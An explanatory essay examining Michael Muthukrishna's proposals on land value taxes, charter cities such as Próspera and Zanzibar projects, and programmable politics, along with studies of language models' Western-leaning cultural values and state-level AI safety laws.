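Muthukrishna hopes that the middle class elsewhere will come to support a land value tax once people realise how little land they own. He told Mindscape that 25,000 people own half of Britain. If that figure counts acres, as such figures usually do, it is a poor guide to who would pay the tax, because a moor is worth far less per acre than a London terrace. Many ordinary homeowners would face large bills, and whether they gained overall would depend on which other taxes the land value tax replaced.

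### Could it replace the other taxes?

Muthukrishna says a land tax could replace income, sales and capital gains taxes, and in the Sydney lecture he suggested a rate of 6% would be enough. The tax base is large. Garcia, who hosts an economics podcast, cites an estimate that land makes up roughly a third of the world's wealth.

Britain's official statistics allow a rough check. These are round figures for 2022–23, with the same 5% return as before:

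| | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Market value of land | 7,000 |
| 6% of that value | 420 |
| Income tax, VAT and capital gains tax | 426 |
| Ground rent for one year | 350 |
| Revenue from a 6% tax once land prices adjust | 190 |

At first the claim looks almost exactly right, since 420 is very close to 426. But the tax lowers the price on which the government charges it. With ground rent R, a required return r and a tax rate t, the price of land becomes R / (r + t), and the revenue is

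R × t / (r + t).

A 6% tax would take 6/11 of the ground rent, or about £190 billion, which is less than half of what the three taxes raise. Even a tax that took all the ground rent would fall short by £76 billion, and National Insurance would have to continue.

George's followers reply, reasonably, that abolishing other taxes would itself push up rents. People with more take-home pay can bid more for a home in a good location, and firms with lower taxes can bid more for a shop. If every pound of the abolished taxes ended up in ground rent, total ground rent would rise to £776 billion, land prices would stay near £7 trillion, and the 6% tax would raise £423 billion. The claim therefore holds only if nearly all the savings go to landowners, with workers and companies keeping little.

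Higher rents are more likely to absorb a tax cut in a city than in a country. If workers and firms can move freely in and out of a small city, a tax cut draws them in until rents have risen enough to offset most of the gain. Fewer people can move into a whole country, so workers and firms there would probably keep more of the gain. On this point, Muthukrishna's proposal to start with cities is stronger than his claim that a land tax could pay for the American military and Medicare.

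A new city's land is worth little until it has roads, drains and people, so the city must borrow or find an investor long before the tax brings in much. Hong Kong and Singapore avoided part of this problem because their governments own most of the land and lease it out. But a government that relies on revenue from land has a reason to keep land scarce, and Hong Kong's homes are among the least affordable in the world.

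A listener commenting under the Mindscape transcript raised a different objection, that much privately owned land in the American West is wild or nearly so, and a tax on it would push owners to build industry there to pay it. Most remote land has a low ground rent and would owe little. The objection is much stronger at the edge of a growing city. If the plot in the earlier example is a wood that would fetch 10,000 a year as a building site, its owner would owe 8,000 a year even if the trees were left standing. Legal protection would solve this, because land on which nobody may build has little value as a building site. But Muthukrishna also wants looser planning rules, so a city would have to decide which land to protect before it introduced the tax. The tax would also encourage owners to build on empty plots in the centre, which could reduce some of the demand for building on woodland.

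### New cities in practice

Muthukrishna said in Sydney that he was involved in a new city in Zanzibar, but did not name it. At least two projects there fit the description. Fumba Town began with an agreement in 2015 and covers 150 acres of coast. According to its own website, it had sold almost 1,400 flats and houses by September 2025 (Fumba Town, 2025), which is a small base on which to test a tax system. The Charter Cities Institute signed an agreement in 2023 to work with its developer and the African School of Economics. *Zanzibar plans cyber city for digital nomads* (Palamountain, 2026) describes Dunia Cyber City, a newer plan for a special economic zone on 71 hectares nearby, with rules friendly to cryptocurrency.

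Lutter also hosted Muthukrishna on the Charter Cities Podcast, in the episode *Michael Muthukrishna on Cultural Evolution and the Human Advantage* (2025). The episode's description covers Neanderthals, religion, falling fertility and stagnant institutions, but does not mention charter cities.

Honduras has been the hardest test of whether a start-up city can keep its autonomy. Romer advised on the country's first charter-city law but left the project in 2012, complaining that the government had not told him about its dealings with investors. The Supreme Court struck the law down that year. Congress then removed four of the judges and passed a new version in 2013. The company Próspera set up its city on the island of Roatán under the new law. Residents elect some members of the city's council, but the company's appointees can block their decisions.

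In 2022 a new Congress in Honduras voted unanimously to repeal the law. Próspera's parent company responded with an international arbitration claim for nearly $11 billion, about two-thirds of the country's annual budget. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional. In February 2025 the arbitrators rejected Honduras's argument that the company should have gone to local courts first. The party that had created the zones returned to the presidency in January 2026.

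Brandeis's idea of a laboratory depends on failed experiments doing little harm to the rest of the country. Honduras, however, may have to pay billions for ending one. Investors do need some protection, because nobody will build a city if the next government can cancel its rules. But a guarantee strong enough to reassure them also stops voters from abandoning an experiment they dislike, which creates a new kind of path dependence.

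Charter Cities Institute quotes Lutter as saying that the movement should not put too much weight on Romer or Honduras. That is fair, since Próspera is a single case with an unusually bitter history, but Romer's earlier project in Madagascar also collapsed when the president who had invited him lost power.

In 2023, Donald Trump proposed that the US government hold a contest to charter up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. By 2025, a coalition that included people from Próspera was lobbying for legislation, with exemptions from federal regulators as a main attraction. Muthukrishna's plan also uses empty land and new rules, but its start-up cities are meant to find out which rules work, while the lobbyists already know which rules they want to remove.

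### Who gains and who has a say

In Cato Unbound's *The Future Is Already Here* (2018), the geographer Sarah Moser accuses new-city projects of consistently disregarding legal protections for tribal and indigenous land. She adds that autonomous zones still rely on existing states for research, transport, security and stable financial markets. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Moser on Innovative Governance* (2018), Lutter accepts that projects can fail when idealism outweighs pragmatism, but argues that charter cities can improve government by bypassing officials who would resist reform.

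Start-up cities that bypass officials can also bypass voters. Advocates usually answer that people who dislike a city's rules can leave. That option protects a software developer with savings and two passports, but it gives much less protection to a cleaner whose children go to school there, and none to people in the next village who share the city's water but never agreed to the project. Muthukrishna's own theory gives another reason to want elections and a free press in start-up cities. Other cities can learn from failures only if somebody reports them, and a company selling plots has good reason not to report its own.

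Another worry is that new cities will compete mainly by cutting taxes, since they can offer low taxes immediately while good schools and trusted courts take time to build. Companies could then move in, hire workers educated elsewhere in the country, and pay little towards educating the next generation. Advocates point out that nearly 200 countries already compete for investment. A land value tax is a better answer, because a company can move its profits to another city but not its land. Muthukrishna's two proposals support each other here, provided that national governments get a share of the revenue.

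New cities may also turn into enclaves for the rich. Fumba Town's website describes the project as a mix of investment, living space and holiday homes, and Dunia Cyber City is aimed at digital nomads. In an interview published by the Charter Cities Institute, which is part of the start-up city movement, a speaker notes that less than 10% of San Francisco's population works in tech, and that most of the recent escape from poverty came through industrialisation, starting with trades such as textiles. This suggests that start-up cities would help the poor more by attracting factories than by attracting remote workers.

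AIPT's *'Theory of Everyone' is paradoxically narrow-minded* points to Sidewalk Toronto, a smart-city project that Google's parent company, Alphabet, abandoned after it had raised questions about surveillance and governance. The review accepts that a single start-up city might produce a pocket of innovation without involving the whole country, but criticizes the book's next chapter for returning to national policies, including heavy taxes on inherited wealth. Muthukrishna told Mindscape that clever planning, capital flight and the wish to provide for one's children hinder estate taxes. A city would find these taxes even harder to collect, since a rich family could avoid them by moving to the next city. Moving would not let the family avoid a tax on its land, because the land would stay behind.

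## Programmable politics and the connection to AI

Muthukrishna treats start-up cities as a step towards what he calls programmable politics, but he has said little in public about what that means. On Mindscape in 2023, he said he had no time to explain it and left that to the book. In his 2024 Sydney lecture for the UNSW Centre for Ideas, he called it "a little out there" and "a little tech bro". The name suggests political rules that run as software, or that people can rewrite as easily as software. He did not say on either occasion which rules he meant, whether computers would carry them out, or who could change them. Some media scholars use the phrase differently, for the way digital platforms shape politics and can manipulate what people see.

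He was clearer about the problem it should solve. In Sydney he doubted that democracy works for millions of strangers who want different things, and he complained that some institutions date from the age of whale oil and horse-drawn carriages. He said his aim was to "design institutions that can evolve and discover solutions".

If programmable politics means rules written as software, Muthukrishna's theory gives reasons for and against it. Cultural evolution depends on accurate copying, and software would let one city copy another's tax rules exactly. But the written rule is usually the easy part of an institution to copy, and turning an anti-nepotism law into a computer program would not make anyone less dependent on relatives.

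Who can change the program matters more. If an elected council can amend it by an ordinary vote, the city has faster administration but much the same politics. If the program enforces itself and nobody can easily amend it, the city's rules are even more path dependent than the US Constitution. If a small group of engineers can change it, they govern the city.

### Cultural software and schools

Muthukrishna's views on AI build on his claim that human intelligence lies in the ways of thinking that a culture passes on. In February 2024 he told Clearer Thinking that these are like software, and that nobody could understand ChatGPT by examining the processor it runs on. His favourite evidence comes from the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria, who visited Uzbekistan as schooling was spreading there. Luria told people that bears are white where it snows and that it snows in Novaya Zemlya, then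 asked what colour the bears there were. People who had been to school said white, while those without schooling said they had never been there, or guessed brown because they had once seen a brown bear.

Muthukrishna and his colleagues found something similar in southern Africa with a question about boats made of sand. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, suggested that unschooled people might simply refuse to accept a strange premise. Muthukrishna agreed and said that going along with a hypothetical is a learned skill. That seems right, but then the evidence shows only that schools teach one useful habit of thought, not that intelligence in general is cultural.

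In Sydney he described AI as a "fourth line of information", after genes, culture and a person's own experience. Research usually reports what works for the average person, he said, but people want to know what worked for someone like them, and AI could search human knowledge for the answer. He also thinks AI should change what schools teach. They still follow a model built to produce factory workers, and the mathematics they teach stops before the 20th century. He told Mindscape that in Estonia's trial of practising in class, the teacher also helps pupils use the internet and AI.

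Muthukrishna has a stake in AI. His LSE staff profile, *Dr Michael Muthukrishna*, names him as founder of the London School of Artificial Intelligence and chief science adviser to the AI start-up Electric Twin. It also lists "how humans can best work with artificial intelligence" among his research topics.

His advice on schools is in tension with his advice on innovation. He told Clearer Thinking that it makes little sense to have pupils memorise facts that anyone can look up. Later in the same interview he said that new ideas come to people with a "prepared mind", who understand a problem well enough to recognise a piece of the solution. A pupil who has looked everything up and remembered little will have a less prepared mind. Schools would have to find out which facts are worth knowing by heart. They could reasonably test this locally, since a school can compare its pupils with those at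 a neighbouring school and drop the idea after a year.

### The second enlightenment

Muthukrishna thinks the present is closer to a second enlightenment than to the fourth industrial revolution people often call it. On his account, the first enlightenment did little for living standards by itself, but it left Britain with printing presses, guilds and a habit of exchanging ideas, so people could make good use of coal once they had it. The internet now connects the collective brain more fully than before. He told Mindscape that tweets and shared articles play the role that coffee houses and pamphlets once did, and that they annoy people because they bring in ideas from outside the group.

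The internet also lets small groups form. At a London event in August 2023, he called this the biggest thing the internet had done, according to *Embracing the Future of Humanity with Art & Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by Templeton World Charity Foundation, which has funded some of his research. Gay people in small villages and patients with rare diseases can find others like themselves. So can conspiracy theorists and about 300,000 people who enjoy photographs of bread stapled to trees.

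Small groups that try different things in view of one another look a lot like structured diversity. Selection is the weak part, because an online group can grow without being right, whereas a city that copies another city's bus system can at least check whether the buses run on time. Muthukrishna accepts that the internet both isolates people and exposes them to new ideas, and he calls which effect is stronger an empirical question. He also thinks false information matters less than whom people trust. If he is right, a well-run trial in one city won't persuade people elsewhere who distrust whoever reports the result.

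### Whose psychology do language models resemble?

In Sydney the host, the biologist Rob Brooks, complained that ChatGPT wanted him to write like an American middle manager. Muthukrishna replied by citing *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), a paper by some of his collaborators, including Henrich. The paper objects to claims that language models perform like "humans", because people differ so much between societies. Muthukrishna was not an author, but the paper uses the measure of cultural distance he helped to create.

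Atari and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT, sampling 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. Across 262 variables, GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain and Australia. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

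They then measured how closely GPT's answers matched the average answers in each country, and compared that match with the country's cultural distance from the United States. In the 49 countries with a distance score, the correlation was −0.70, so distance accounts for about half of the variation in how well GPT's answers matched (0.70² = 0.49). Income per person and the UN's Human Development Index were more strongly correlated with the match, both at 0.85. GPT's answers therefore resembled those of people in rich, developed countries at least as clearly as they resembled those of people culturally close to Americans.

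Two further tests did not depend on opinions. In one, GPT picked the two of three things that belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies tend to pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other test, GPT listed ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It listed personal traits more often than family and social roles, as WEIRD people do.

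Atari and colleagues thought the training text was the most likely cause, but they did not test that. Later work has repeated the result but disputed the explanation. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) placed ten models on a standard map of the world's values, and all ten landed in the self-expression half, where Western countries cluster. Chinese models trained heavily on Chinese text landed there too, and a model adapted to represent Arabic-speaking culture gave answers that could not be placed on the map. The paper therefore attributes the Western result mainly to the test, which consists of ten questions in English.

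That can't be the whole explanation. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) used personal dilemmas instead of a short questionnaire and tried seven languages. Three leading models still gave more individualist answers than survey data from ten countries would predict, with the largest gap in Nigeria. The exception was Japan, where the models seemed to rely on an old stereotype and portrayed people as less individualist than they are. Switching to the local language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but made no difference to GPT-5.4's. A language model scored the answers, so some of the bias could come from the scoring.

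These results are a problem for the idea of AI as a guide to what works for "people like me", because the guide is likely to be best for people who have already been studied extensively. Muthukrishna told Brooks that shared AI advisers might squash cultural diversity, but he hoped that people would each have an agent tuned to them. Simple instructions don't achieve this. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models told to answer as someone from a particular country moved only part of the way towards that country's real answers. The simulated people also agreed with one another far more than real people do. The paper proposes building simulated people from the spread of values in actual surveys, which is closer to what Muthukrishna hopes for.

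### How AI bears on institutional experiments

Muthukrishna himself connects AI to his proposals in two areas, schools and wealth. He says schools are too path dependent to have worked out what AI means for them, but that somebody will work it out and benefit. Asked in Sydney whether it matters that a few rich people are collecting the gains from AI, he called it "a massive problem" that could end in something like serfdom, and offered the land value tax as one of several remedies.

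A land tax is a poor fit for this problem because most of an AI company's value is in its software, chips and staff, and the company can put a data centre on cheap land. The tax would collect a share of the new wealth only where that wealth pushed up rents, as it does when well-paid engineers compete for homes near the office.

The theory also implies that AI could reduce the variety of policies cities try. If fifty mayors ask the same chatbot how to fix their housing markets, they may get fifty versions of one answer, and cities learn less from trying the same idea than from trying different ones. But AI could also make it much easier for a small city to find out what others have tried and to copy it accurately.

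Henrich's model of skill captures both effects. Suppose a group needs about 83 learners to keep a skill. If AI tutors cut the typical learner's shortfall by two-fifths and the spread of results by one-fifth, the group needs only about 24. If they instead cut the shortfall by one-fifth and the spread by two-fifths, it needs about 440. So a tool that makes almost everyone better can still make a skill harder to sustain if it makes people's attempts similar enough.

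In his conversation with Carroll and in Sydney, Muthukrishna did not discuss how governments should regulate AI or handle systems that people might fail to control. His method can still be tried on those questions.

### When a failure doesn't stay local

Trial and error works when failures are small, visible and reversible. Many uses of AI meet those conditions well enough. If a town lets software sort its planning applications and the software sorts them badly, applicants complain and the town goes back to using clerks.

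A very capable model is different from an ordinary policy because people anywhere can copy it, misuse it or lose control of it. If each of fifty states allows a trial with an independent 1% chance of causing irreversible harm that spreads everywhere, the chance that at least one trial does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Each additional trial therefore raises the risk for everyone, including people in states that refused to take part, whereas more trials of ordinary policies add knowledge at little extra risk.

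The speed of AI development causes problems even when the harm is mild. A trial that takes three years will produce results about AI models that companies have long since replaced. As in the models of animal learning, copying is of little use when conditions change that fast.

American states have started to experiment. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which makes developers of the largest models publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Opponents of such laws want federal rules to override them, a step called pre-emption, because they think differing state rules will hold companies back. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice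 Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so pre-emption depends on Congress and the courts.

California and New York resemble Brandeis's laboratories, except that the same few companies serve both states. A company that builds a system for reporting to New York within three days can also use it for California, and a disaster caused by one of its models would affect both states at once. Comparing the two will therefore reveal very little about which deadline makes people safer. It could still show how many reports each state receives, whether officials understand them, and what compliance costs.

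Good ideas also aren't always adopted nationally. In Sydney, Muthukrishna cited California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements as a state experiment that had become federal law in April 2024. The Federal Trade Commission had issued a national ban, but a court in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect.

The best reply on Muthukrishna's behalf is that a single regulator can also be wrong, and its mistakes may go unnoticed for years if nobody else is doing things differently. Many jurisdictions learn faster than one. They can also agree on common limits and experiment with how to enforce them. All of them might forbid the release of a model that fails a safety test, while one uses government inspectors, another licenses private auditors and a third makes insurers responsible. A second team could then recheck a sample of the models to see which inspections had missed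 something.

Muthukrishna already accepts this kind of arrangement elsewhere. He said on Mindscape that the Catholic Church has lasted because a central authority lets the Jesuits try unusual things. In Sydney, he praised Australia for treating a few norms as non-negotiable for refugees while welcoming other differences.

A common limit on AI would have to cover countries as well as states, and Muthukrishna's theory is discouraging about that. He doubts that competing countries will slow their growth for the sake of the climate, and the same reasoning applies to holding back AI companies. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an interview with Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses whether governments could solve this problem together. By Muthukrishna's account of cooperation, they will do so only if each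 expects to gain more from the agreement than from racing, so the agreement needs a way to detect and penalize cheating.

Common limits can outlive their usefulness too. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder draws on the same theory to warn against locking in values or other cultural features too early, and recommends a society that stays open to variation. This is a reason to avoid releasing a technology that nobody can withdraw, and equally a reason to write review dates into any worldwide rule, because no country would be outside the rule to show that another approach works better.
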